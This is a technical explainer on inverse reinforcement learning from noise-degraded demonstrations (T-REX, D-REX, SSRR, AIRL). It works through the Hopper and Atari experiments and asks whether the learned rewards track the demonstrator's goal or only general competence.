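# Learning rewards from noise-degraded policies, and whether they capture goals or general competence

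## Learning a reward from better and worse behavior

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning that trains an agent from recordings of somebody doing a task. An agent that copies a clumsy demonstrator usually ends up clumsy too. Two methods from 2019 and 2020, D-REX and SSRR, try to get around this limit. They train an agent to copy the demonstrator, mix in random actions to make the copy perform worse, and treat the amount of randomness as a measure of how bad the behavior is. From many such examples they estimate a reward, a numerical score for what the demonstrator seems to want, and then train a new agent to collect as much of that reward as it can. The new agent often outperforms the demonstrator. It is less clear that the reward captured the demonstrator's goal, since random actions worsen nearly everything an agent does, including abilities that any goal would need.

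### A robot that hops

Gymnasium's *Hopper*, a standard test environment, simulates a two-dimensional robot with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. Every 0.008 seconds, the agent reads the state, which consists of eleven numbers (the height and tilt of the torso, three joint angles, and six velocities, including forward speed). It then chooses an action, which consists of three torques, one per joint. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from the start until the robot falls or 1,000 steps (eight simulated seconds) have passed. A snippet is a short section of a trajectory.

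In Hopper, the reward at each step is 1 point for being "healthy", plus the forward speed in meters per second, minus a thousandth of the sum of the squared torques. Healthy mainly means that the torso stays above 0.7 meters and tilts by less than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. The run ends when the robot stops being healthy, usually because it has fallen. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and the torque penalty lowers it by at most 3 points in a full run. A robot that stands still for the whole run has a return of about 1,000. One that hops at a steady 2 meters per second has a good return, about 3,000, and a third of that comes from staying healthy.

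In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives the reward and adjusts its policy by trial and error until the return is high. In imitation learning, the agent doesn't receive the true reward, which scores what the demonstrator is trying to achieve. It has only trajectories, such as a few recordings of a person steering the hopper with a joystick and getting it to shuffle along at only half a meter per second.

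The simplest use of such recordings is behavioral cloning, which is supervised learning with each recorded state as an input and the demonstrator's action in that state as the correct answer. The *D-REX Project Page* says the network learns to do what the demonstrator did, "mistakes and all", so the clone of a shuffling demonstrator shuffles too.

### Why a poor demonstrator comes out looking good

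Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain the recordings, and then optimizes it. Most IRL algorithms search for a reward under which the demonstrator's behavior is optimal or nearly optimal. For the shuffling hopper, a reward that peaks at half a meter per second fits this criterion much better than one that rises with speed, because under the second reward the demonstrator was making a large mistake at every step. So the algorithm selects the first reward, and an agent that optimizes it learns to shuffle.

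Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, attribute the difficulty to maximum likelihood. Fitting a reward to make the recorded behavior probable tends to assign high reward to frequent states and actions, whether or not they are good. Some IRL methods allow for error by modeling a demonstrator who usually, but not always, picks the better action. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), who introduced SSRR in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, acknowledge that such methods can recover the right reward when the demonstrations are only slightly flawed. But they write that, in general, the resulting policy will not be much better than the demonstrations.

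A reward of zero everywhere also makes any demonstrator look optimal, because no behavior then beats any other. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), which introduced D-REX, gives a less trivial case. A learned reward can correctly rank the expert first and still assign equal returns to two other policies, even when one is far worse than the other. With such a reward, a hopper that moves slightly slowly would get the same return as one that falls immediately.

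Rankings help because they include information about suboptimal behavior. Ranking trajectory B above trajectory A rules out the zero reward, which gives both the same return. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison adds an inequality that the weights must satisfy. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons among all trajectories leave strictly fewer candidate rewards than optimal demonstrations do. An optimal demonstration shows that the best trajectory beats the others, but not how the others rank.

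### T-REX and its loss

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built an algorithm on this idea and named it T-REX, for Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation. It starts from a handful of demonstrations in order from worst to best. A neural network takes in a state and puts out a number, the learned reward for that state. Adding these numbers up over trajectory A gives its learned return R(A), and likewise for B. The model's probability that B is the better of the two is

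P(B better than A) = exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

If B ranks higher, the loss for the pair is minus the logarithm of this probability, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss across all pairs. The loss depends only on the difference between the two returns. The probability formula is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, from 1952. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had already used the same loss to train agents from human judgments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

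In an invented example, a hopper averages 0.2 meters per second over the 50 steps of snippet A and 0.6 over the 50 steps of snippet B, which comes from the higher-ranked trajectory. If the learned reward is just a single weight w times forward speed, then R(A) = 50 × 0.2 × w = 10w and R(B) = 50 × 0.6 × w = 30w.

| w | R(A) | R(B) | P(B better than A) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
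| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

Training therefore increases w from zero. Once w is positive, a snippet at 2 meters per second has a learned return of 100w, far above either A or B, although the data contain no such snippet. The reward learned from the demonstrations favors higher speed, so an agent that optimizes it will try to move faster than the demonstrations do.

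The learned reward is not guaranteed to keep rising with speed beyond the best demonstration, though. A reward that rises up to 0.6 meters per second and then falls would fit A and B equally well. A single weight cannot produce that shape, but a neural network can, so the reward at higher speeds depends on how the network generalizes. Brown and colleagues credit the many pairwise constraints with limiting this problem, and their evidence is empirical.

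For the simulated robots, they trained on 5,000 random pairs of 50-step snippets and averaged the outputs of five networks. Each snippet inherits its label from the whole trajectory, which makes some labels wrong because the best moment of a bad run may well be better than the worst moment of a good one. In the hardest Hopper condition, T-REX received the nine worst trajectories from an agent in training, the best of which covered 3.70 meters. The agent trained on the learned reward covered 15.13 meters, compared with 15.94 for the best agent trained on the true reward. It also received the standard torque penalty, which produced no forward movement on its own. GAIL, a leading imitation method of the time, reached 8.09 meters from the same demonstrations, so older methods can sometimes outperform their demonstrations, though they usually don't.

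The result was more mixed on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. The worst demonstrations showed the robot crawling. T-REX raised the distance from 12.52 to 46.90, but the robot still crawled, just faster. An agent trained with the true reward reached 199.11. On the four-legged Ant, T-REX sometimes failed outright, reaching only 7.34 when the best demonstration had reached 54.64.

### Where the ranking comes from

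T-REX needs somebody to rank the demonstrations, though twelve demonstrations make only 66 pairs. Christiano and colleagues, who collected comparisons throughout training, needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per experiment, at three to five seconds a judgment. People also make mistakes. When Brown and colleagues asked six crowdworkers to compare each pair of Atari videos, the majority verdict matched the true order for 88% of the pairs in Breakout but only 59% in the racing game Enduro, where guessing at random would get 50%. T-REX tolerates a fair amount of such error. The workers had not played the games, and the experimenters regard their accuracy as a lower bound.

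Labeling effort is still a concern. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, learn from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", partly because ratings may take people less effort than comparisons. *TROFI* (2025) still uses T-REX's method of fitting a reward, applying it to a ranked subset of a fixed dataset.

A bigger obstacle than the effort of ranking is that the demonstrations may give no basis for a ranking. A competent operator's ten recordings may all be about equally good, and videos collected from the internet come without scores. Brown and colleagues gave this as the reason for D-REX, which generates worse trajectories by adding random actions to a clone of the demonstrator. SSRR does the same and also estimates how much each level of randomness reduces performance. Neither method needs human judgment to order the trajectories,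 and the number of trajectories is limited only by simulator time.

### Worse at the goal, or worse at everything

A person who compares two hopper videos knows that the robot should move forward, but a noise level doesn't contain that information. Suppose that random torques made snippet A above slower than B and also made the torso rock more, at an average of 0.9 radians per second in A and 0.5 in B. If the learned reward is −u times the rate of rocking, then R(A) = −45u and R(B) = −25u. The gap is 20u, just as it was 20w for speed, so the last two columns of the table come out the same. A reward for steadiness therefore fits the ranking as well as a reward for speed, but an agent could maximize it by standing still.

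Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the underlying problem in general form by splitting an agent into a reward and a planner. The planner turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and clumsiness. For any policy and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that policy. The shuffling hopper could be a bad planner's attempt at speed or a perfect planner's pursuit of a shuffle, and observing its behavior cannot settle which. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because some of the simplest are degenerate, such as a reward of zero combined with a planner that ignores rewards.

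In these terms, injected noise damages the planner but leaves the reward unchanged, so only ability varies between noise levels. The method relies on the assumption that a less able demonstrator mainly achieves less of what it wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) makes a related distinction between trained agents that are capable but pursue the wrong goal and those that lack the capability to pursue the right one.

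The learned reward, then, might track forward speed. Forward speed is a goal-specific feature, meaning a property of behavior that matters for the demonstrator's goal but not for most other goals the same robot could have. For example, MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Hopper* gives this robot separate rewards for moving forward and for jumping high, and Christiano and colleagues taught it to do backflips with 900 human comparisons.

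The reward might instead track balance and clean control of the joints, which are part of generic competence, the abilities that serve almost any goal in an environment. A hopper that cannot land on its foot cannot travel, jump high twice, or finish a series of backflips. A fall that ends the run also leaves the hopper with no further options, and a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) shows that for most reward functions, in a technical sense of "most", actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal.

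The hedge in "almost any" is needed because Gymnasium's limit on tilt would end a backflip almost as soon as it began. Christiano and colleagues removed such stopping rules from their robot tasks because the end of a run reveals information about the task. In Hopper, the true reward includes a bonus for staying up, so staying up is both competence and part of the goal. The simplest reward for competence is a survival reward, which gives +1 for every time step whatever the agent does. Brown and colleagues thought the risk real enough to compare D-REX against it.

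The remaining possibility is an incidental feature, which correlates with low noise in the data but serves neither the goal nor competence. Suppose the joystick operator always landed with the robot's knee at one angle, though other angles would have worked as well. The clone inherits this habit and random torques disturb it, so the angle becomes a good predictor of low noise. The idea follows Tien, He and colleagues (2022), who in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* separate the features that cause the true reward from "nuisance" variables that merely correlate with those features. They use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward predicts preferences well on test data but yields poor behavior when an agent optimizes it.

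Confusions of this sort can arise without noise. T-REX was given correctly ranked demonstrations of the video game Pong, but Brown and colleagues still found that the learned reward favored longer games without a significant win or loss. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar result when they collected all comparisons at the start of training. Their Pong agent sometimes avoided losing points without scoring any, which led to very long rallies. In those runs, competence at keeping the ball in play had replaced winning.

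A learned reward that captured only one feature of the hopper's behavior would be easy to recognize. A reward for speed would produce a fast robot, a reward for balance would produce a motionless one that scores about 1,000 points, and a reward for the knee angle would probably produce one that moves its knee to that angle and falls over. A mixture is more likely than any of these, and its proportions are hard to infer from the score alone. For example, a robot that moves at 1 meter per second for a full run earns about 2,000 points, but half of them are for staying on its foot.

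## How D-REX and SSRR turn injected noise into a reward

The demonstrations, the noisy runs and a number of design choices determine what reward D-REX or SSRR learns. Some choices that look like implementation details, such as where a snippet starts, change which features of behavior correlate with low noise.

### D-REX, step by step

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) starts by cloning the demonstrator. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, two tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, Brown and colleagues used one demonstration of 1,000 steps and trained a network to reproduce its actions by minimizing squared error. For Atari games, they used ten demonstrations and represented the state as the last four screen images. The demonstrators were agents trained on the true reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The experimenters stopped training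 when the agents were much better than random play but well short of what PPO eventually reaches.

The next step adds noise to the clone, written π_BC. A robot has n torques, each between −1 and 1, and at every step the noisy clone's action is

- π_BC(s), with probability 1 − ε
- a uniformly random point in [−1, 1]ⁿ, with probability ε

An Atari game has a finite number of actions, |A|. A random draw sometimes lands on the clone's own choice, so the probabilities are

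- 1 − ε + ε/|A| for the action the clone would choose
- ε/|A| for each other action

With six actions and ε = 0.25, the clone's choice has a probability of about 0.79 and each of the others about 0.04.

The draws at different steps are independent, so the noise is a series of brief jolts. At ε = 0.05, the hopper receives a random set of torques about once every 0.16 seconds. These jolts directly upset timing and balance. They affect broader aspects of behavior, such as which way the robot travels, only when their effects add up.

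D-REX then runs the noisy clone to generate 100 trajectories. The MuJoCo experiments used 20 noise levels (0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05) with 5 runs at each, and the Atari experiments used 5 levels (0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) with 20 runs at each. The lowest Atari level is above zero because a clone that always responds to the same screen in the same way often gets stuck. In Breakout, for example, it may lose the ball and never launch another.

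The noise levels alone determine the labels. The trajectory with the lower ε counts as better, so one that happens to go well at ε = 0.5 still ranks below one that goes badly at ε = 0.25. Two trajectories from the same noise level count as equal and form no training pair, which leaves 4,750 ranked pairs in MuJoCo and 4,000 in Atari.

From here on, D-REX works the same way as T-REX, fitting a network to the ranked pairs with the same loss, so it has the same weaknesses. Kim and colleagues constructed a small one-step problem in which every reward that maximizes the T-REX likelihood leads to a suboptimal policy, and they note that the counterexample also applies to D-REX. For each MuJoCo task, D-REX used three networks, each trained on 5,000 pairs of snippets, and averaged their normalized outputs to get the reward. For each Atari game, it used one network and 40,000 pairs, with a fifth of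 the pairs held out to decide when to stop training.

Finally, PPO trains a new agent on the learned reward for 1 million steps in MuJoCo and 50 million frames in Atari. The *D-REX Project Page* describes the procedure as modular, so another imitation method could supply the initial policy, other disturbances could replace random actions, and another preference-learning algorithm could replace T-REX.

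### What the cropping and pairing rules do

Like T-REX, D-REX compares snippets instead of whole trajectories, which produces more training data and keeps the network from relying on trajectory length. Suppose a clean hopper lasts 1,000 steps and a noisy one falls after 50. A constant reward of 0.01 per step gives them returns of 10 and 0.5, and the loss for the pair is below 0.0001. The network would fit the label almost perfectly without learning anything about speed, posture or control. If both trajectories are cut to 50 steps, the constant reward gives each a return of 0.5, and the loss rises to 0.69, its value when the network rates both snippets as equally likely to be the better one.

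The MuJoCo snippets had a maximum length of 50 steps and no minimum. If a 20-step snippet from a run that ended early were paired with a 50-step one, their difference in length would partly predict the label. Chen and colleagues describe the two snippets in a D-REX pair as equally long, which would rule this out.

Survival can still influence the reward through the states. When a run lasts only 60 steps, every 50-step snippet from it includes most of the approach to the fall, whereas a snippet from a full-length run shows a robot that is still up. D-REX's reward network can therefore learn to give low reward to a low or tilted torso. The network doesn't receive the actions, but it can use their immediate effects on the joint velocities, which are part of the hopper's state and change abruptly after a random torque.

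Another rule, used only for MuJoCo, discards pairs of noisy runs whose noise levels differ by less than 0.3, which leaves 105 of the 190 possible pairs of noise levels. Brown and colleagues say that this made reward learning more stable by removing bad examples, presumably pairs in which the noisier run was better. But it also makes the comparisons coarse. The noiseless clone is compared only with runs at ε = 0.3 or above, and if the robot can barely stay up at 0.3, these comparisons separate hopping from falling over. They contain little information about the difference between a decent hop and a slightly faster one, and an agent needs that information to improve on the demonstrator.

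The Atari rule requires the snippet from the less noisy run to start no earlier in its game than the snippet from the noisier run starts in its own. The rule comes from T-REX, where Brown and colleagues found that it improved performance. They thought this was likely because it prevents comparisons between a late part of a bad game and an early part of a good one, and because it encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. In T-REX, the program first picks a snippet from the worse game, then one from the better game that starts at the same time or later. If the games are equally long and much longer than the snippets, the snippet from the worse game starts halfway through on average, and the one from the better game starts three quarters of the way through.

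So the label is now correlated with lateness as well as with low noise. The network isn't given the time as an input, but the screen often shows how far a game has progressed. In Breakout a late screen has fewer bricks, and breaking bricks is the goal, so the rule pushes the reward in the right direction. In Enduro the lighting changes along the track, so the network could learn to assign high reward to lighting that appears only late in the race. That lighting is incidental to the goal, although a car has to keep racing to reach it. In general, a reward that rises with time also favors longer games, so the rule may bring back some of the preference for survival that cropping removed.

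D-REX also masked the score, the number of lives and similar displays, a step introduced in T-REX to stop the network from simply reading the score or counting its digits. The masking helps in judging what the reward encodes, because without it a good result might show only that the network had found the true reward on the screen.

### SSRR's objection to the ranking loss

Chen and colleagues based SSRR (Self-Supervised Reward Regression) on a criticism of D-REX: its loss uses the order of the noise levels but ignores the distances between them. They prove a small theorem to make the point. Take three trajectories with noise levels ε₁ < ε₂ < ε₃ and learned returns r₁, r₂ and r₃. Hold r₁ and r₃ fixed and look for the r₂ that gives the lowest loss. Two of the three comparisons involve r₂, and together they contribute

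log(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)) + log(1 + exp(r₃ − r₂))

A higher r₂ increases the first term, because the middle trajectory then looks too good next to the best one. It decreases the second term, because the middle trajectory then stands out more clearly from the worst. The two effects balance when r₂ − r₁ = r₃ − r₂, which means that

r₂ = (r₁ + r₃) / 2

For example, with r₁ = 4 and r₃ = 0, the sum is 0.25 at r₂ = 2 and 0.50 at r₂ = 3.5. The calculation doesn't use the values of ε, so noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% give the same answer as 0%, 50% and 100%, even though a policy with 1% noise usually performs almost as well as one with none.

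The algebra is right, but the 1% example overstates the problem for D-REX in practice. The proof treats each return as a number that training can set freely. In D-REX, a network computes the returns from the states, and runs with 0% and 1% noise contain nearly the same states. Very similar snippets would appear on both sides of the comparison, so the loss would be lowest if their returns were nearly equal. The MuJoCo experiments would also have discarded that pair because its noise levels differ by less than 0.3. The proof also depends on r₁ and r₃ being fixed, because otherwise the loss keeps falling as the three returns spread further apart and has no minimum.

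A more realistic case has noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 and a hopper that already stops making progress at 0.3. All three comparisons pass the 0.3 rule, and the loss still favors a return for the middle run halfway between the other two. Distance traveled doesn't fit that spacing well, because it barely differs between the two noisy runs. Joint jerkiness may fit it well, since each random torque can add to it. If so, even spacing would make the learned reward depend more on the effects of noise and less on the demonstrator's goal.

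### AIRL, the source of SSRR's initial reward

To estimate how much each noise level hurts, SSRR needs some reward to score the noisy runs with. It gets one from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built on the idea of training two networks against each other. One is a policy. The other is a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the demonstrator and not from the policy. Each round of training has four steps:

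1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator to tell the demonstrator's states and actions from the policy's.
3. Turn the discriminator's output into a reward, which is high where the behavior resembles the demonstrator's.
4. Improve the policy on this reward.

The discriminator has a particular form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. This probability can be computed from the policy, so only f needs to be learned. If the demonstrator takes an action more often than the policy does, training raises f for that action. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s), so raising f leads the policy to take the action more often.

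When the policy matches the demonstrator, the best discriminator outputs D = 1/2 everywhere. In GAIL, the older method that T-REX was compared with, the discriminator then contains no information that could serve as a reward. In AIRL, D = 1/2 implies f(s, a) = log π(a|s), so f is still useful because it is high for actions the demonstrator often takes in a state and low for those it rarely takes.

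That sounds like a measure of resemblance, but it has a second interpretation if the demonstrator is optimal. Fu and colleagues show that, in an environment without randomness,

f = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the true reward, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and V(s) is the return that an optimal agent can expect from state s onward. Over a whole run, if later steps count for less by the same factor γ, the V terms cancel except at the start and the end. What remains is the true return plus those two end terms. An AIRL reward learned from an optimal demonstrator could therefore measure fairly well how much noise hurts performance at the demonstrator's task.

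SSRR, however, uses AIRL on suboptimal demonstrations. AIRL's derivation then implies that r is a reward the demonstrator's behavior would maximize, such as one for shuffling. SSRR relies on its later steps to remove this bias.

Fu and colleagues have another reservation about this form of f, which they call "entangled". It judges each action by what the demonstrator would do under one set of dynamics, so it can reward mimicry when the dynamics change. They propose splitting f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where the reward g depends only on the state and h absorbs the rest. If the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment meets certain conditions, g equals the true reward up to a constant. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the same result. Chen and colleagues describe AIRL with the unsplit f(s, a), so this guarantee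 doesn't apply to SSRR's initial reward as they present it.

### Fitting the curve and the final reward

SSRR takes two things from AIRL. The AIRL policy replaces D-REX's clone, and f scores the noisy runs. Noise enters in the same way as before, by mixing the policy with uniformly random actions:

π_ε(a|s) = εU(a) + (1 − ε)π(a|s)

U(a) is the uniform distribution over actions. Adding up f over a run gives its initial return. SSRR then fits an S-shaped curve to the initial returns of all the runs, as an estimate of the noise-performance curve:

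σ(ε) = c / (1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))) + y₀

Here c is the size of the drop, y₀ is the value at the bottom, x₀ is the noise level at the middle of the drop, and k sets the steepness and is negative when the curve falls. Chen and colleagues chose this shape because it closely matched the true curves of agents they had trained on ten tasks. They call the fit a low-pass filter because it smooths out erratic scores from the AIRL network.

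As an invented example, let c = 2,000, k = −15, x₀ = 0.3 and y₀ = 500.

| Noise level ε | Target return σ(ε) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,478 |
| 0.05 | 2,454 |
| 0.3 | 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 595 |
| 1 | 500 |

For trajectories at noise levels 0, 0.05 and 1, the midpoint theorem would put the 0.05 trajectory at 1,489, while SSRR's target keeps it close to the highest value.

The last stage fits a new reward network R_θ, and the loss is the average over trajectories of

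(Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t) − σ(ε))²

As written, the sum covers every step of a trajectory, so length would again affect the learned reward. A longer run adds up more rewards, and a small constant reward could reproduce part of the curve. The SSRR paper's appendix shows that the implementation avoids this by training on snippets of 50 to 500 steps and scaling the target in proportion. In the example, a 100-step snippet from a 1,000-step run at ε = 0.3 gets a target of 150.

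Chen and colleagues also turned off the rule that ends a Hopper or Ant run when the robot becomes unhealthy. They explain that with the rule on, the true return is almost proportional to the length of the run, so any positive constant reward would correlate nearly perfectly with the true return. Turning the rule off makes every run last 1,000 steps, so the noise level can't be inferred from length. A fallen robot stays in the data, and its posture can still affect the reward.

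All runs with the same noise level get the same target, even if AIRL scored one of them much higher than another. The AIRL reward therefore affects the final reward only through the four numbers that describe the curve. Two of them hardly matter for the final agent, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy has the highest return, and neither does adding a fixed amount to every step when all runs are equally long. The other two are k and x₀, the steepness and position of the drop. If AIRL's reward is biased toward the demonstrator, SSRR discards most of that bias at this point, along with most of what AIRL had learned about the goal.

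SSRR's final reward also takes the action as an input, which D-REX's does not. A uniformly random torque is often unlike anything the policy would do in the same state, so the network might estimate the noise level directly from the actions. A reward that gave a fixed amount for each policy-like action would fall in a straight line as ε rises. It would fit the flat ends of the S-shaped curve poorly, but it would capture the overall decline, and nothing in the loss specifically discourages it.

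### Noisy-AIRL

AIRL may score noisy runs unreliably because its discriminator trains on the behavior of the demonstrator and of the current policy, which comes to resemble the demonstrator. By the end of training, the discriminator has had little recent training on the stumbles and awkward postures that appear when SSRR adds noise, yet the curve depends on its scores for those states.

Chen and colleagues therefore add noise during AIRL training too, and call the result Noisy-AIRL. In each round, about half of the policy's runs are clean, and the others have noise levels from 0.05 to 0.25. The discriminator's loss becomes

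−E_demo[log D(s, a)] − E_noisy[(π(a|s) / π_ε(a|s)) × log(1 − D(s, a))]

where E_demo is an average over the demonstrations and E_noisy an average over the noisy policy's runs. The fraction is an importance weight, a standard correction for data that come from a different distribution than the one of interest. Take a robot with a single torque between −1 and 1, so that the uniform density is 0.5, and let ε = 0.25. If the policy gives some torque a density of 2, the noisy policy gives it 0.125 + 1.5 = 1.625, and the weight is 1.23. If the policy gives it a density of only 0.01, the weight is 0.08. Random torques thus count for very little, and the discriminator doesn't mistake them for the policy's own choices.

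The weight corrects for the choice of action in a state but not for how the robot got there. This is useful because the discriminator needed training on the awkward states it had been missing. Runs with more than 25% noise may still take the robot into states that even Noisy-AIRL has hardly covered.

Chen and colleagues needed a different kind of noise for a real robot arm that played table tennis, because they controlled it by setting joint speeds and couldn't replace these with uniformly random values. Instead, they added between zero and eight randomly generated Gaussian disturbances to each joint's speed command, which kept the movement smooth. Performance clearly got worse from level 0 to level 8. The noise level in SSRR therefore only has to be a setting that makes behavior worse, not the probability of a random action.

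### Where the goal can enter

D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than a random policy and that performance gets worse as noise increases. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that the decline may not be steady in more complex domains, and that D-REX also treats the demonstrations as equally good. SSRR relaxes these assumptions only partly. It estimates how fast performance declines, but its S-shaped curve cannot fall and then rise. It also needs AIRL's reward to be accurate enough to place the drop at the right noise level.

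Brown and colleagues use features to explain why such a procedure might find the goal. A feature that is more common in noisy runs probably lowers the true reward, one that is more common in clean runs probably raises it, and one that is equally common at all noise levels can be ignored. Information about the goal comes from how the clone behaves without added noise. If the demonstrator hopped backward instead of forward, for example, the noise levels and labels would stay the same, but the clone would hop backward, noise would slow it down, and the learned reward should favor backward speed.

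The same reasoning applies to any other regularity in the clone's behavior that noise disrupts, such as balance or a habitual knee angle. It also means that the learned reward won't reflect a goal the demonstrator never comes close to achieving. If the operator wanted the hopper to clear an obstacle and it failed every time, the clone would fail at every noise level. Clearing the obstacle would be equally rare in all the runs, so by the rule about features, the reward would not depend on it.

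Some information about the goal comes from the experimenters. The start-time rule in Atari builds in the assumption that later usually means further along. Brown and colleagues added recordings of an idle player as the lowest-ranked examples, which builds in the assumption that doing nothing is bad. They also trained three agents per task and reported the one with the best true score. Chen and colleagues fitted five rewards each for SSRR and D-REX, then trained each method's final agents on the reward that correlated best with the true one, a choice that someone with only the demonstrations could not have made.

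## What theory says an ordering by noise can identify

The case for D-REX begins by comparing the cloned policy's behavior with random actions. A recording of Breakout shows a paddle and walls in every frame, and the number of bricks falls over time. From the recording alone, an algorithm can't infer that the player cares about the bricks and that the paddle and walls are just part of the game. A run with random actions makes this easier to infer because it has the same paddle and walls but many more bricks left. Noisy runs therefore act as a control group, showing what the environment produces by itself, and the remaining differences come from the policy.

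Brown and colleagues base their rule on this comparison, rewarding features that noise makes rarer and penalizing those it makes more common. The rule ignores all other features, which they describe as a form of feature selection. They treat two earlier methods, which compared demonstrations with random or slightly perturbed trajectories, as special cases of D-REX with one noise level and hand-picked features. More noise levels can add information about the features' relative importance. For example, if a hopper loses speed at low noise but falls only at high noise, the comparisons at low noise mostly reflect differences in speed.

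Because the experimenters inject the noise independently of what the robot is doing, any systematic difference between noise levels is caused by the noise and not by, say, a harder starting position. Ordinary recordings rarely support such a causal conclusion. But the comparison only identifies the effects of the cloned policy's control. For example, a driver's steering gets the car to its destination and also keeps it on the road, and random turns of the wheel would disrupt both.

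### How accurate the reward has to be

An agent can beat the demonstrator without having exactly the right reward. Brown and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for learned rewards that are weighted sums of features, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The trained agent will have a higher true return than the demonstrator if

J* − J_D > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

J* is the highest achievable true return, and J_D is the demonstrator's true return. The term e is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and γ is the discount factor. The term d is the largest gap between the trained agent and the best possible policy in the expected discounted total of any one feature.

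At γ = 0.99, the condition multiplies the reward error by 200, but discounted returns also add up over many steps, so a steady reward of 1 has a return of 100. Suppose d is zero, the best hopper averages 4 points per step, and the demonstrator averages 1.5. The gap in returns is then 250, so the learned reward can be wrong by almost 1.25 in every state. In general, when d is zero, the error must be less than half the gap per step. The term d can be dropped if reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the learned reward, because no other policy, including the one that is best under the true reward, can then have a higher learned return.

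Because e is the largest error in any state, including states that no demonstration or noisy run reached, a large error on one posture is enough to void the guarantee. The theorem also applies to a learned reward from any source and has no term for noise, so it does not show whether ranking by noise makes e small.

### Random comparisons and noise comparisons

The other formal results concern how quickly rankings narrow down the reward. Let w be the list of feature weights and Φ the feature totals of a trajectory. Ranking trajectory j above trajectory i requires

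w · (Φ_j − Φ_i) > 0

Geometrically, the candidate weights fill a ball. Each comparison slices the ball through its center and discards one half. Brown and colleagues call the remaining volume the reward ambiguity, and they prove that a complete ranking of policies never leaves more of it than knowing the best policy does. They also calculate how many random comparisons remove x percent of the ambiguity:

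k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

For 99 percent, k is 6.6, so seven comparisons are enough.

The calculation assumes that each comparison halves the remaining candidates. The regions that correct comparisons leave overlap more than this assumes, because they all contain the true weights. With two features and comparisons in random directions, k comparisons leave 1/(k + 1) of the candidates on average, so removing 99 percent takes 99 comparisons. With many features the halving assumption is nearly right, but the remaining volume is a poor guide to how an agent would behave, because seven comparisons restrict at most seven directions. If the features are the 256 units in a hidden layer like those of D-REX's MuJoCo reward networks, at least 249 directions remain unrestricted.

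Noise comparisons aren't random constraints either. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample random constraints on an unknown reward, and they offer noise injection as a practical way to get a wide variety of ranked trajectories. But the average feature totals at different noise levels all lie on one curve from the cloned policy to the random policy, so every comparison between noise levels is a difference between two points on that curve.

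If the curve were a straight line, all the comparisons would point the same way and count as one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) covers this limiting case while correcting an earlier theorem. It considers policies whose visit counts, meaning how often they take each action in each state, lie on a single line. Returns change steadily along a line, so any reward that isn't constant along it either matches the true order or completely reverses it. A ranking of these policies therefore excludes half of all rewards, however many policies it includes. The earlier theorem comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), who note more generally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that ranking less diverse policies constrains the reward less.

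The curve in D-REX bends because the noise enters at every step. In a hallway example from Skalse and colleagues, an agent that flips a coin once and then always goes left or always goes right behaves very differently from one that flips a coin before every step. If D-REX flipped one coin per run to decide whether the clone or the random policy controlled the whole run, the averages would lie exactly on a line. With a flip at every step, the disturbances compound, and how far the curve bends depends on the environment.

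The scatter of individual runs around the averages adds less information than it might seem to, because the labels depend only on ε, but it does influence which reward training selects among those that fit. If the feature differences between two snippets are independent and normally distributed, the ranking loss is lowest when each feature's weight is twice its average difference divided by the variance of that difference. For example, if the less noisy snippet is faster by one standard deviation on average and smoother by three, smoothness gets three times as much weight as speed, with both measured in standard deviations. The true reward doesn't enter this calculation, so the features that track noise most reliably get the most weight, whether or not the demonstrator cares about them.

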